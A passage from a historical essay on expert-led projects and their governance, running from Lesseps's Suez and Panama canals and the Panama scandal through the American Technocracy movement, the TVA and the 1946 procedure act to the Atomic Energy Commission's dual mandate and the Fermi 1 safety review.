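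Egypt also supplied the labour, through the *corvée*, a traditional duty that took peasants away for a month at a time to maintain waterways. ANMT's *Règlements sur l'emploi des ouvriers indigènes*, an entry in a French labour archive, lists rules on employing native workers from July 1856, more than two years before the company had shareholders. In *The Turbulent History of the Suez Canal*, an interview with Cailloce (2020), the historian Caroline Piquet says Said suggested using the corvée and that 400,000 peasants worked under it between 1859 and 1862. She says tens of thousands are thought to have died. Gamal Abdel Nasser, later Egypt's president, spoke of 120,000 deaths, but Piquet knows of no accurate archives to support that number.

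Britain protested loudly, partly from self-interest. Said's successor, Ismail, withdrew the forced labourers, and in 1864 both sides accepted Napoleon III as arbitrator, although his wife was related to Lesseps. He ended forced labour on the canal and returned much of the land to Egypt, but ordered Egypt to pay the company 84 million francs in compensation, including for the loss of forced labour. ICCA, an international arbitration council, files its record of the case, *Affaire du Canal de Suez*, under both forced labour and legitimate expectations.

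The company replaced the peasants with machines. The engineers Paul Borel and Alexandre Lavalley designed dredgers for the different soils along the route, and these removed about three quarters of the 74 million cubic metres dug from the main canal, most of it between 1867 and 1869. Lesseps had bet that someone would invent a solution once the need became urgent, and he was right. The canal took ten years and about twice its original capital to build, and opened in November 1869. Ships carried only about 400,000 tons through it in 1870, against a forecast of 5 million, but traffic grew as steamships replaced sail. By 1880 the shares had more than quadrupled in value.

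Egypt missed most of that gain. Ismail had borrowed heavily to pay for the canal settlement, cotton, public works and his court. In November 1875, unable to meet his debts, he sold Egypt's shares to the British government for about £4 million. In 1880 Egypt also sold its right to 15 per cent of the profits, so the state that had taken the largest financial risk on the canal no longer had any share of the returns. Britain occupied the country in 1882.

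### The Paris congress of 1879

In 1878 Colombia granted a syndicate of French promoters a concession to build a canal across Panama, then a Colombian province. In May 1879 Lesseps presided over an international congress in Paris to choose a route. He had picked many of the more than 130 delegates. The American naval officers and engineers preferred Nicaragua, where ships would rise through locks to a large lake. Lesseps wanted a sea-level canal without locks across Panama, because locks would delay ships and Suez had none. The syndicate's concession would be worthless if the congress chose Nicaragua. Lesseps's company later bought the concession for 10 million francs.

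Adolphe Godin de Lépinay, a chief engineer of the Ponts et Chaussées who had worked in the Mexican tropics, proposed the best alternative to a sea-level canal. He wanted to dam the flood-prone Chagres River to create a lake in the Panamanian highlands, with locks at both ends. Ships would cross most of the isthmus on the lake, and the builders would have far less to excavate. The Suez engineers had done something similar on flat land when they let the sea into the dry basin of the Bitter Lakes. Godin de Lépinay voted against the sea-level plan, saying he would not burden his conscience with unnecessary deaths and wasted capital.

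The congress approved Lesseps's plan by 74 votes to 8, with many delegates absent or abstaining. Only 19 of the 74 were engineers, and just one of those had been to Central America. The objectors divided their support between two countries, and French delegates could dismiss the Americans as advocates for an American project. Lesseps could also counter any technical warning by citing Suez, where Stephenson, one of the most famous engineers in Europe, had wrongly called the canal hopeless while earning large fees from a competing Egyptian railway. Lesseps told the congress that Panama would be easier than Suez to begin, finish and maintain, although he had never been there and nobody had completely surveyed the route.

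Ferdinand de Lesseps visited Panama at the end of 1879, in the dry season, and joked that the only health problem had been his wife's sunburn. The technical commission that travelled with him found more earth to move than the congress had expected, yet lowered the cost estimate.

| Estimate | Excavation, million cubic metres | Cost, million francs |
|---|---|---|
| Paris congress, May 1879 | 45 | about 1,200 |
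| Technical commission, early 1880 | 75 | 847 |
| Lesseps, on the voyage from Panama to the United States, 1880 | no new figure | just over 650 |

Investors were at first warier than the delegates. In August 1879 Lesseps tried to sell 400 million francs of shares without the banks' help, and the public bought less than a tenth of them. In December 1880 he offered 300 million francs of shares, paid large banks a 4 per cent commission and spent more than 1.5 million francs on favourable newspaper coverage. This time more than 100,000 people applied, for twice as many shares as he was selling, although no independent engineer had endorsed the new cost estimate in the meantime.

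### Disease and the lottery loan

Work began in 1881. The rains brought floods and landslides, and yellow fever arrived that summer, but Lesseps publicly denied that there was an epidemic. The usual estimate is that about 22,000 people died between 1881 and 1889, most of them West Indian labourers. It comes from William Gorgas, the American army doctor who later ran the canal's health service. He had to guess how many people had died outside the company's hospitals. Contractors' men had to pay for treatment, so many of the sick never entered a hospital and their deaths went unrecorded. The true total could be well above or below his figure.

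By 1885 the Panama company was short of money and asked permission to issue lottery bonds, which enter their holders in draws for cash prizes. French law banned lotteries, so each such loan needed its own statute, like the one Parliament had passed for Suez in 1868. This time the government sent an engineer, Armand Rousseau, to inspect the works. He concluded in 1886 that the company could not finish a sea-level canal with the time and money it had, though he thought France should not let the project collapse. Two of the company's own engineers also judged the sea-level plan unworkable.

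The state had therefore obtained the independent review that the Panama project lacked in 1879. Charles Baïhaut, the minister of public works, nevertheless demanded a million francs to put the loan before parliament, and received 375,000. Deputies then asked to see the company's accounts and contracts, and Lesseps withdrew his request for the loan. In October 1887 he accepted a temporary canal with locks, which Gustave Eiffel was to build. After a second campaign, with petitions from investors and secret payments to deputies, the law of 8 June 1888 let the company borrow 720 million francs. The law disclaimed any state guarantee, but many savers probably took a special act of parliament as a recommendation.

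Investors bought fewer than half the bonds. A last appeal failed in December, and a court ordered the company's liquidation in February 1889. The company had raised more than a billion francs, largely from small investors, and had dug at least 50 million cubic metres. The Americans, who took over the project in 1904, dug far more and built a canal with locks and an artificial lake.

### The scandal and its effects

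In September 1892 *La Libre Parole*, the antisemitic writer Édouard Drumont's newspaper, began publishing accounts of the Panama canal company's bribes. Jacques de Reinach, a banker who had distributed much of the money, died suddenly on the night of 19 November. Two days later a deputy told the chamber that the company had paid more than 150 deputies. The government fell within a week. Newspapers and banks had received much more than politicians, often through lawful fees.

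In February 1893 a Paris court sentenced Lesseps and his son Charles to five years in prison for fraud and breach of trust, and Eiffel to two. The highest appeal court overturned the verdict in June because the prosecution had begun too late. In a separate corruption trial, Baïhaut confessed and received five years. The jury acquitted the other members of parliament, including a deputy whose change of mind had decided the 1888 committee vote on the loan.

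Parliament changed the law twice in 1893. In July it created a single representative for all the Panama bondholders, so that they could sue together. In August it made every new joint-stock company a commercial one, whatever its business. The courts had treated Panama as a civil company because its business was digging a canal, and that status kept it out of ordinary bankruptcy. Legislators had been debating company reform since a bank crash in 1882, so the scandal probably sped up the August law more than it inspired it. France had already made influence peddling a crime in 1889, after a scandal over the sale of state honours.

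Promoters could still raise money much as Lesseps had. Until 1907, France did not require companies to publish a basic notice before selling securities to the public, and newspapers continued to take money to recommend investments, notably Russian bonds. Company directors also kept their seats in parliament. An account of the 1893 elections republished by entreprises-coloniales.fr lists several among the winners, including the prince d'Arenberg, a new director of the Suez company. It also records that every minister who ran won noticeably more votes than in 1889.

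The public lost trust in the Panama project itself. When the liquidator organised a successor company in 1894, the public bought few shares, and most of the capital came from contractors and financiers who invested to settle claims against them. Some politicians lost their seats, and the scandal may have contributed to the socialists' large gains. It also strengthened the antisemitic movement. Drumont concentrated on Reinach and two other Jewish intermediaries, although the Lessepses and nearly all the politicians who took money were not Jewish. As with the railways in the 1840s, much of the backlash targeted Jews, and relatively little targeted the rules that had let promoters mislead investors.

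### Acemoglu and Johnson's warning about vision

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make Lesseps their main early example in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that he combined optimism about technology with faith in private finance and indifference to people outside Europe. This vision helped him persist at Suez but made him ignore evidence at Panama, where his fame persuaded others to follow him. They conclude that societies should ask whose vision directs a technology and whom it harms.

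Egypt's loss of its shares and Piquet's account of the corvée both support them on the harm to Egypt. They are less reliable on the French background. They write that the French state's attempts at long-distance railways floundered while private companies succeeded, and that Enfantin wanted the state to do little beyond granting concessions. Both claims fit badly with the 1842 law's reliance on state engineers and with the Saint-Simonian engineers' preference for state construction.

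They also argue that the Americans succeeded at Panama where the French had failed because setbacks led the Americans to change managers and methods. That is true but incomplete, because the Americans also had funding from the US Treasury and knew that mosquitoes spread malaria and yellow fever, which scientists established only after the French company had failed. The Roots of Progress blames the French failure on putting a diplomat, Lesseps, in charge instead of an engineer, but engineers also made his mistake of favoring a sea-level canal. In 1906 a board of engineers advising the US government still recommended one by eight votes to five. President Theodore Roosevelt and Congress sided with the minority.

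Acemoglu and Johnson probably overrate persuasion as well. A hostile review, *Economists Being Economists* in Issues in Science and Technology, remarks on how impressed they are by the persuasive power of men like Lesseps. His fame was enough to win over the congress in Paris, but it did not sell the shares in August 1879 or get the loan through parliament in 1886. He succeeded on later attempts, after paying banks, newspapers and politicians. Acemoglu and Johnson mention the press payments but not the bribes to deputies, which did more than Lesseps's vision to counter Rousseau's report.

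## The American technocrats and engineers in government, 1919–1945

In 1919 the American economist Thorstein Veblen began publishing essays about who should run industry. He distinguished industry, which produces goods, from business, which seeks profit and often gets it by holding output down. *The Engineers and the Price System* (Veblen, 1921) proposed replacing the owners with a "soviet of technicians" (soviet is Russian for council). A small directorate of engineers would allocate fuel, materials and labour among the main industries and control the transport of goods to consumers. Economists would advise it, but anyone with a background in big business would be ineligible, because Veblen thought such people could judge production only by its profits.

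He did not expect any of this soon. Engineers were loyal to their employers, he wrote, and the public saw them as "a somewhat fantastic brotherhood of over-specialized cranks". Edwin Layton's history *The Revolt of the Engineers* (1971) supports this doubt. The reformers the book describes in the engineering societies, such as Morris Cooke, wanted the profession to serve the public and be less beholden to the utilities. Few wanted to abolish private ownership, and many of their colleagues hoped to become managers.

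Howard Scott was more impatient, and in 1920 he became chief engineer of the Technical Alliance, a New York group that planned to survey American industry and measure its waste. Adair's *The Technocrats 1919-1967* (1970) reproduces the group's membership list, which included Veblen, the electrical engineer Charles Steinmetz and the forester Benton MacKaye. But a colleague of Veblen's reported that nobody had consulted most of the men listed, and that Veblen had complained about the use of his name. The Alliance studied coal, milk distribution and a few other subjects, then fell apart in 1921 after Scott refused to hand over its accounts.

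### Machines and the price system

The technocrats called any economy that distributes goods through money and prices a "price system". The geophysicist M. King Hubbert gave the fullest version of their case against it in *Technocracy Study Course* (1934), although the book named no author and he may not have written all of it. *Technocracy Study Course*, as reproduced by the *2010 On Line Technocracy Study Course project* (2010), argued that producing more had once required more labour, so wages rose along with output and people could buy what they made. Machines running on coal, oil and water power now raised output while reducing working hours. Wages would therefore fall behind, goods would go unsold, and the few large companies that dominated each industry would cut production together. The book concluded that an economy that paid people for their hours could not distribute abundant goods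 that took hardly any labour to make.

This was a fair description of 1932, when factories stood idle while people went without their products, but it was weaker as a forecast. An early article in *Time*'s Science section reported the technocrats' finding that American employment had peaked in 1918, and their claim that half the unemployed would still lack jobs if factories returned to their 1929 output. But about 57 million American civilians had jobs in 1947, compared with fewer than 48 million in 1929. Cheaper production had destroyed jobs but also created new industries, and governments had found they could increase purchasing power without abolishing money.

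The technocrats' political model was the Bell telephone system, where superiors who understood the work appointed some 300,000 people to their posts and nobody voted on technical decisions. The *Study Course* proposed to run all of North America this way and to replace states and provinces with numbered rectangles of latitude and longitude. But telephone engineers agreed to judge success by whether calls went through, and there is no such agreed test for governing a continent, because its people disagree about what they want.

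### How an energy certificate would work

The technocrats wanted to replace money with certificates denominated in energy. In an invented example, a Technate, their name for the new society, has 100 adults and draws up a budget for two years, the period used in the *Study Course*.

| Step | Energy units |
|---|---|
| Energy the Technate can afford to use | 1,000,000 |
| Set aside for roads, schools, hospitals and children | 400,000 |
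| Left for adults' own consumption | 600,000 |
| Equal share for each of 100 adults | 6,000 |
| Cost of a pair of shoes, if a factory uses 4,000 units to make 200 pairs | 20 |
| One adult's balance after buying a pair | 5,980 |
| That adult's total spending over the two years | 5,000 |
| Unspent share, cancelled at the end | 1,000 |

A clerk records the sale and cancels the certificate, so the shop does not keep the 20 units as it would keep money. Nobody can save, lend or steal certificates, so nobody can grow rich from them. If every adult leaves 1,000 units unspent, the Technate uses 100,000 units less energy than it had allowed for, and the unused fuel stays in the ground.

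*The Energy Certificate* (Fezer, 1938), a pamphlet for the public, described a sample certificate recording a man's purchase of size 11 shoes for 23 of his 13,090 units. The certificate also showed his sex, age group, district and exact job. One of the conveniences Fezer mentioned was that officials could trace a person's movements across the continent through his purchases.

The scheme would have kept good records of fuel use and purchases, but it had no satisfactory way to compare unlike goods. A violin might take no more energy to make than a pair of shoes, and so cost the same 20 units. If sixty people wanted violins and the only skilled maker could finish two, a market would raise the price. The Technate could not do this, because its prices had to equal the energy cost, so it would have needed a queue or an official to decide who got them. Its prices also left out the maker's scarce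 skill, because Fezer excluded human effort from the calculation on the ground that it supplied less than 2 per cent of the energy used. He defended the scheme by saying that it applied only where goods were abundant, but some goods, such as houses with a sea view, stay scarce even when machines make others plentiful.

Measurement also could not settle priorities. An engineer can calculate how much energy a hospital or a road requires, but not which one people need more. The split between 400,000 units for public works and 600,000 for consumers is a political choice, which the *Study Course* left to a "Continental Control".

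Plans would also have been hard to change in the middle of a budget period. Factories could use daily sales records to respond to rising demand for shoes, but a flooded copper mine would be harder to deal with. The energy needed to make each remaining copper wire might hardly change, so users would have no reason to switch to aluminium, whereas a rising price would push those who could switch most easily to do so. The planners would have to find out for themselves who could manage without copper, which is close to Hayek's objection about scattered knowledge.

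### The craze of 1932–33

By 1932 Scott was directing an Energy Survey of North America from a room at Columbia University. Walter Rautenstrauch, who headed Columbia's industrial engineering department, had given him the space, and an architects' relief committee supplied unemployed draftsmen. The team planned 3,000 charts covering a century of production, employment and energy use, and had finished about 150 when the *New York Times* reported on the project in August.

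By December, Technocracy was widely discussed. One California press sold 10,000 copies of a pamphlet on it in two days. The Technocrats Magazine (1933) warned of a revolt of the unemployed and of half the population losing their homes. Time listed some of the claims that had caused the excitement, including that one machine made 442 light bulbs a minute and replaced 10,000 men. The survey, which carried the name of a great university, seemed to offer scientific proof that the Depression was no ordinary slump.

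Scott's figures proved to be wrong when checked. John Van Deventer, editor of the trade journal *Iron Age*, knew the industries concerned. According to *Denouement*, an online account of the movement's decline, he found that output per worker in the iron industry had risen 23-fold in fifty years, not 650-fold as Scott had claimed. Scott had also claimed that each flour worker produced 30,000 barrels a day, when the true figure was 500. The real increases were large enough to support a serious argument about unemployment, but errors on this scale discredited people who based their claim to authority on measurement.

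Reporters meanwhile looked into Scott's past. Former associates had believed he held a doctorate from a technical university near Berlin, but Time found that he had worked in a cement-pouring gang at Muscle Shoals, a wartime nitrate project in Alabama, and later sold floor polish. The technocrats proposed to put engineers in charge, but the American Engineering Council, which represented the main engineering societies, accused them of using questionable data.

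On 13 January 1933 Scott tried to answer the critics in a speech to bankers, industrialists and economists at the Hotel Pierre in New York. A national radio network carried the speech. He spoke haltingly, blamed the press and said that Technocracy had "no theory of the assumption of power". Five days later Columbia's president denied any academic connection. On 24 January newspapers reported that Rautenstrauch and three other leading members had resigned. The university continued the research without Scott. The sociologist Henry Elsner, whose research Adair uses, counted 18 favourable and 38 hostile articles in the *New York Times* over the five weeks to 28 January.

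The craze was fading before Franklin Roosevelt took office on 4 March, so his New Deal probably does not explain why it faded, though some historians attribute the decline to it. William Akin, in *Technocracy and the American Dream* (1977), argues that the technocrats failed because they never worked out a political theory of how to achieve the change they wanted. Scott's speech supports him. The movement despised politics, so it could ask its supporters only to study and wait.

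### Technocracy Inc. and the Canadian ban

After the split, Scott led Technocracy Inc. The writer Harold Loeb led the more reformist Continental Committee on Technocracy, which broke up within a few years. Scott predicted that the price system would collapse by 1940, and briefly brought the date forward to 1937. His organisation grew after the newspapers lost interest. Adair dates its peak to 1938–40, and Elsner found sections in more than twenty American states and Canadian provinces, with the west coast strongest. Members drove grey cars and later wore grey uniforms, which encouraged comparisons with fascism.

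When Britain declared war in September 1939, Scott telegraphed the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, to oppose conscription for any war overseas, and warned that the continent would hold offending politicians responsible. The Canadian government banned Technocracy Inc. on 21 June 1940. *The Last Utopians*, from Canada's History, records that the government banned about a dozen other organisations at the same time, including the Communist Party and the Jehovah's Witnesses. King told parliament that the technocrats aimed to overthrow the government by force. Police seized the Vancouver section's files and arrested several members elsewhere, including Joshua Haldeman, a grandfather of Elon Musk. Later writers have used this family tie to link today's technology leaders to Technocracy.

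There is little sign that the members were dangerous. Scott told them to obey, and in Vancouver they took down their signs and met in one another's homes. The ban seems to have come from sweeping wartime controls more than from a considered response to expert rule. The Mulroney Institute's *Defence of Canada Regulations* reports that the government used the same regulations to ban more than thirty organisations and intern 2,423 people. King's government lifted the ban in October 1943.

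By then Technocracy Inc. had reversed its position. Its "Total Conscription" plan would have drafted every adult up to age 65, taken over all business and abolished state and local government until six months after the war. The organisation bought newspaper advertisements across the United States and at first proposed Scott as director general of defence. Hardly anyone outside the movement welcomed the idea.

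### What Technocracy changed in law

Adair found that the movement had no discernible social or political effect on the wider society, and no American statute adopted energy certificates or gave engineers the powers that Scott wanted for them. The movement came closest to government in 1934, when Loeb's survey of how much American industry could produce received federal relief money. The money paid for the study and some salaries, including Loeb's 45 dollars a week, but it did not change policy.

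MacKaye, who was on the Technical Alliance's list, worked for the Tennessee Valley Authority, and Leland Olds, also on the list, later chaired the Federal Power Commission. But the list is poor evidence of membership, and both men had careers in planning or public power that owed nothing to Scott. Veblen's influence is easier to trace through his former student Wesley Mitchell, a leading economist who sat on the New Deal's first planning board. Mitchell had learned from Veblen to study institutions and collect statistics, but he did not propose to put engineers in charge of the country.

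### The Tennessee Valley Authority

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in May 1933, four months after Scott's broadcast, but the plan behind it was older. Senator George Norris had campaigned through the 1920s for public operation of the dam and nitrate plants at Muscle Shoals, where Scott had poured cement. Congress passed versions of Norris's plan in 1928 and 1931, but President Coolidge blocked the first and President Hoover the second. Roosevelt expanded the plan into a federal corporation responsible for flood control, navigation, electricity and fertiliser across the whole river basin. The act put three directors in charge and prohibited political tests in hiring.

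TVA gave trained specialists far more power than the technocrats ever had, and these specialists delivered much of what they promised. Their chain of dams controlled floods and opened the river to shipping, and by 1945 TVA was the country's largest producer of electricity. The economists Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti (2014) found that the region's gains in factory jobs outlasted the federal subsidies, although its gains in farm employment did not, and that the increase in national manufacturing productivity was worth more than the programme cost. The losses fell heavily on the families the dams displaced, about 3,000 of them at Norris Dam alone. Tenants, who had no land to sell, received little help.

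David Lilienthal, a lawyer who joined the board in 1933 and became chairman in 1941, thought that such an agency could also be democratic. In *TVA: Democracy on the March* (1944), he accepted that a modern economy needed experts and large organisations, but he wanted a federal agency with broad powers to make its decisions in the region, through local partners. Town power boards and farmers' cooperatives distributed the electricity, and state colleges showed farmers how to use new fertilisers. He believed that experts who lived near the results would have to explain themselves and persuade people. Lilienthal kept this faith in public enterprise when he became the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, though he later criticised the promotion of nuclear power.

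The sociologist Philip Selznick tested Lilienthal's claim by interviewing TVA staff and reading their files during the war. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) he described what he called co-optation, in which an organisation brings outsiders into its leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to its stability or existence. TVA was a new federal agency in a region suspicious of Washington. It won local support by handing its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges and their county agents, who had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation and its better-off members.

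These partners then changed the agency. TVA's agricultural staff opposed other New Deal agencies that helped poor tenants and promoted soil conservation. TVA also gave up its early policy of keeping a wide strip of public land around the reservoirs, because the policy had offended landowners. It worked with the white colleges and largely passed over the black ones. Local people did take part, but most of them already had influence.

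Selznick saw a practical benefit in the bargain, since farm leaders helped to defend TVA and its electricity programme against powerful enemies. His evidence is mainly about agriculture. In electricity, TVA kept much firmer control and set the resale rates in its contracts with local distributors. Lilienthal was therefore right that the agency had not simply imposed its plans from Washington, but he was wrong to equate cooperation with local institutions with control by the valley's people. Interest groups still influenced TVA's policy, although the agency kept party politics out of its hiring.

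### The planning board that Congress abolished

The National Resources Planning Board began in 1933 as a small committee advising on public works. It changed its name several times and joined the president's executive office in 1939. Under Roosevelt's uncle Frederic Delano, it collected statistics, encouraged states to set up planning boards and published studies of rivers, technology and unemployment. It was hardly a government of experts by the technocrats' standards, because it could not order anyone to start or stop building.

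In June 1943 Congress refused to fund the National Resources Planning Board, ordered it to close and forbade the transfer of its functions to another agency. Three months earlier Roosevelt had sent Congress the board's proposals for much broader social security and public employment after the war. Conservatives, who had gained seats in the 1942 elections, saw the proposals as a plan for permanent New Deal government. Members of Congress also chose dams and harbours through the Army Corps of Engineers, and did not want presidential advisers ranking their projects.

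Distrust of planners was thus part of the reason, along with party politics and Congress's wish to control spending. Unlike Scott's fall, which followed the exposure of his false figures, the vote was not preceded by an accident or exposed error. TVA had customers, contracts and the farm allies Selznick described, while the board had produced reports that few voters would miss. The concessions that made TVA less faithful to its plans probably also helped it survive.

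### Was the 1946 procedure act a reaction to experts?

The Administrative Procedure Act of June 1946 set common procedures for federal agencies. An agency generally had to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and explain the rule it adopted. In formal hearings, the staff who investigated or prosecuted a case could not also help decide it. Courts could overturn arbitrary decisions, as well as decisions made after a formal hearing without substantial evidence.

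Lawyers had been working towards such a law since 1933, when the American Bar Association set up a committee on the subject. In 1938 the committee, under the legal scholar Roscoe Pound, attacked what it called "administrative absolutism". By contrast, James Landis, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, had argued in lectures at Yale earlier that year that modern industry needed specialist regulators with freedom to act. The lectures were published as *The Administrative Process* (1938). This dispute over expert rule concerned commissions that regulated labour relations and finance, and Scott's engineers played no part in it.

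Roosevelt vetoed a harsher bill in 1940, partly because it would have let the courts interfere too much. In *Fierce Compromise* (1996), the legal historian George Shepherd describes the 1946 act as the settlement of a long fight over the New Deal, in which conservatives won procedural limits and liberals kept the agencies. This explains why both parties could accept the act. On his account, the act was only partly a reaction to expert rule, because business groups wanted protection from particular regulators and many lawyers wanted agencies to behave more like courts.

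The act also left much of the experts' power intact. Agencies did not have to invite comments on matters involving public property, grants or contracts, which accounted for much of TVA's work. Agency heads were exempt from the rule separating investigators from judges, and Congress could still tell one agency both to promote an industry and to regulate it.

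## Atoms for Peace and the agency that promoted and regulated reactors, 1946–1962

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the American government a monopoly on nuclear technology. Only the government could own fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium whose atoms split to release energy) or the plants that made and used it. The act also created a class of secret information called "restricted data" and sharply limited cooperation with other countries. In *Controlling the Atom*, a history written for the agency that now regulates American reactors, Mazuzan and Walker (1984) observe that some of the most conservative members of Congress supported this monopoly after careers spent fighting big government. The Cold War was beginning, and they wanted to keep the bomb in American hands.

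A civilian Atomic Energy Commission of five members ran the programme. Its main task was to make weapons, and civilian power was a much lower priority. David Lilienthal, its first chairman, had come from the Tennessee Valley Authority and found the state monopoly frustrating. A few months after resigning in February 1950, he complained in *Collier's* magazine that the American atomic industry was at least as completely state-owned as any Soviet industry.

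Companies were already asking to take part. In 1950 Monsanto offered to build reactors at its own expense to make electricity and plutonium, expecting to recover some of the cost by selling the plutonium to the government. Detroit Edison and Dow Chemical proposed something similar. The Commission began letting company engineers study its secret reactor data in 1951, and in the spring of 1953 business executives, engineers and scientists founded the Atomic Industrial Forum to promote a civilian industry. That June the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which supervised the Commission for Congress, heard more than fifty witnesses, most of whom wanted private reactors and government help paying for them.

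The United States did not urgently need the electricity. A presidential commission had warned in 1952 that fossil fuels might run seriously short as early as 1975, which left plenty of time. Officials worried more about prestige. Thomas Murray, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, spoke of a "nuclear power race" and feared that if the Soviets won it, countries short of energy would side with them.

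### The speech of 8 December 1953

President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to explain the danger of nuclear war frankly to the public, and a Soviet thermonuclear test in August 1953 made him more determined. But he found his advisers' drafts too bleak and wanted to offer some hope. In his speech to the United Nations, he proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their fissionable material to an international agency, which would distribute it for electricity, medicine and agriculture.

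Eisenhower's motives were mixed. Mazuzan and Walker call the speech partly propaganda, and he privately acknowledged that equal contributions would favour the United States, which had the larger stockpile. They also think he sincerely wanted the technology to do some good. The proposal did not slow the arms race, and the American arsenal grew from about 1,000 weapons to about 20,000 during his presidency.

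A long publicity campaign followed. The United States Information Agency sent films, pamphlets and travelling exhibitions abroad, and the Post Office issued an Atoms for Peace stamp in 1955. That August the government flew a small working reactor to Geneva for a United Nations conference, where visitors could look down through the water at its blue glow. Walt Disney presented *Our Friend the Atom* on television in January 1957.

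*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) reports that the few opinion polls from these years were highly favourable and that press coverage was overwhelmingly positive. The campaign probably helped, but it did not create the enthusiasm, since *Newsweek* had described plans for atomic cars and for tiny generators to warm people's clothes in winter as early as 1945.

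The move to private reactors began before Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations in December 1953. The Commission's staff had drafted bills to open the industry by that May, and the speech gave them urgency and a nobler purpose. Other countries wanted reactors just as much but did not want them privately owned. Britain, for example, opened a state-owned nuclear power station at Calder Hall in 1956. The American choice of private ownership owed more to the companies' lobbying and Eisenhower's preference for private enterprise than to enthusiasm for reactors.

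### The Atomic Energy Act of 1954

Eisenhower asked Congress for a new law in February 1954 and signed it on 30 August. It let companies own and run reactors under licence and see much of the restricted data they needed. The government still owned the fuel and lent it to them. The act also made the Commission's early contractors share certain patents for five years, to stop them from dominating the industry.

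The law also gave the Commission its dual mandate. One clause called for a programme to "encourage widespread participation" in developing and using atomic energy for peaceful ends, as far as national security and public health and safety allowed. Another clause, quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), required the Commission to impose on developmental reactors only "the minimum amount of such regulations" that would let it meet its duties, including the duty "to protect the health and safety of the public".

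Congress spent weeks arguing about patents and about whether public utilities would get a fair share of the new industry, but said very little about safety. The committees asserted in their reports that wider participation need not endanger the public, and Congress left the safety standards to the Commission. The drafters took the act's licensing provisions almost word for word from the Communications Act of 1934, which regulated broadcasters.

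Licensing had two steps. A company first applied for a construction permit, which did not require a finished design because hardly anyone could have supplied one in 1954. The Commission's staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, reviewed the design and the site. Once the company had built the reactor, it submitted a final safety report and applied for an operating licence.

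The commissioners readily accepted the instruction to regulate lightly. Their general manager, Kenneth Nichols, said in 1955 that the aim was "to get into the licensee's business as little as possible". Commissioner Willard Libby, a chemist, feared that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The commissioners also knew that a serious accident could ruin the industry, so promoting it gave them a reason to care about safety. But they were rewarded immediately for a new reactor and might never be penalized for a careless permit.

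Under a programme announced in January 1955, the Commission offered companies free research in its laboratories and seven years' free use of fuel, but they had to pay for construction. Democrats on the Joint Committee thought this was too slow and proposed that the government build six pilot reactors. Their bill passed the Senate in July 1956 but failed in the House by 203 votes to 191. Both sides agreed that the country needed reactors quickly but disagreed about whether planners or companies should lead, as technocratic optimists generally have. The threat of government reactors gave Lewis Strauss, a financier who had chaired the Commission since 1953, a strong reason to show that private ones were making progress.

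### "Too cheap to meter"

On 16 September 1954 Strauss told a meeting of science writers in New York that their children would probably enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also predicted longer lives, an end to great famines and effortless travel. Critics of nuclear power have quoted the phrase ever since as the industry's broken promise.

The industry's defenders reply that Strauss was talking about fusion, in which light atoms join together, and not about the reactors the industry was building, which used fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. The Atomic Industrial Forum made this argument in 1980, citing a biographer, former Commission staff and Strauss's son. The Commission had a secret fusion programme that Strauss strongly supported, so he could not have named it in public.

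Strauss almost certainly meant fission. The historian Thomas Wellock, writing in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, found nothing in Strauss's papers to support the fusion theory. The staff's suggestions for the speech concerned reactors, and Strauss talked about fission throughout. A few days later he repeated the prediction when a radio interviewer asked him about commercial power from "atomic piles", an old name for reactors. When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he described fusion power as a very distant prospect.

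But he told the writers that the predictions were his own and that a serious government body should not make any. Utility executives disliked the phrase, partly because fuel made up only a small share of a customer's bill, so even free fuel would not make electricity free. The president of one Cleveland company called it "a myth". The phrase cannot have influenced the 1954 act, because Eisenhower had signed the act more than two weeks earlier. The phrase is better evidence of the mood at the top of the Commission than of what anyone was promising investors.

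### Fermi 1 and the safety committee's letter

The first serious test of the dual mandate came near Detroit. Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, led a group of companies that wanted to build a fast breeder reactor at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit and 30 from Toledo. They named it after the physicist Enrico Fermi. In a breeder, some of the neutrons released by splitting uranium strike a surrounding blanket of another kind of uranium and turn part of it into plutonium. The designers expected Fermi 1 to make about 1.2 times as much fuel as it used. Liquid sodium would cool the reactor. It carries heat away very well, but it burns in air and can explode on contact with water.

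There was little experience with breeder reactors, and it was not encouraging. On 29 November 1955, scientists in Idaho were running a risky test on the government's small experimental breeder when the operator misunderstood an order and used the slower of two ways to shut the reactor down. The whole episode took about two seconds, and although the chief scientist hit the faster control, part of the core melted.

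Cisler's company applied for a construction permit in January 1956. On 6 June the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote to the Commission that there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the reactor could run at Lagoona Beach without public hazard. The Idaho reactor had shown that, under some conditions, the chain reaction in a breeder could speed up as the fuel grew hotter. The committee wanted proof that this could not happen in the new design. It also wanted to know whether melted fuel could collect at the bottom of the vessel, start a new chain reaction and break the containment building.

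Harvey Brooks, the Harvard physicist who led the review of the design, was about 95 per cent confident that further experiments would settle these questions, while some other members were only about 50 per cent confident. Brooks was more troubled that nobody had first built a similar reactor at a remote site. New technologies always produced surprises, he wrote, and many were "matters of apparently trivial detail" that could still affect safety. A prototype would reveal problems that no one had thought to test for.

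The public learned of the letter by accident. On 28 June a congressman accused Strauss of letting private companies move too slowly. Strauss replied that Cisler's group would break ground on 8 August and that he planned to be there, although his agency had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day Murray, who wanted more money for research, read the committee's conclusions aloud to the same congressmen.

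Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee and detested Strauss, asked for the full letter. The Commission offered it only on a confidential basis, and he sent it back. The Commission also refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy, although Harold Price, who ran the licensing staff, had already given one to the company.

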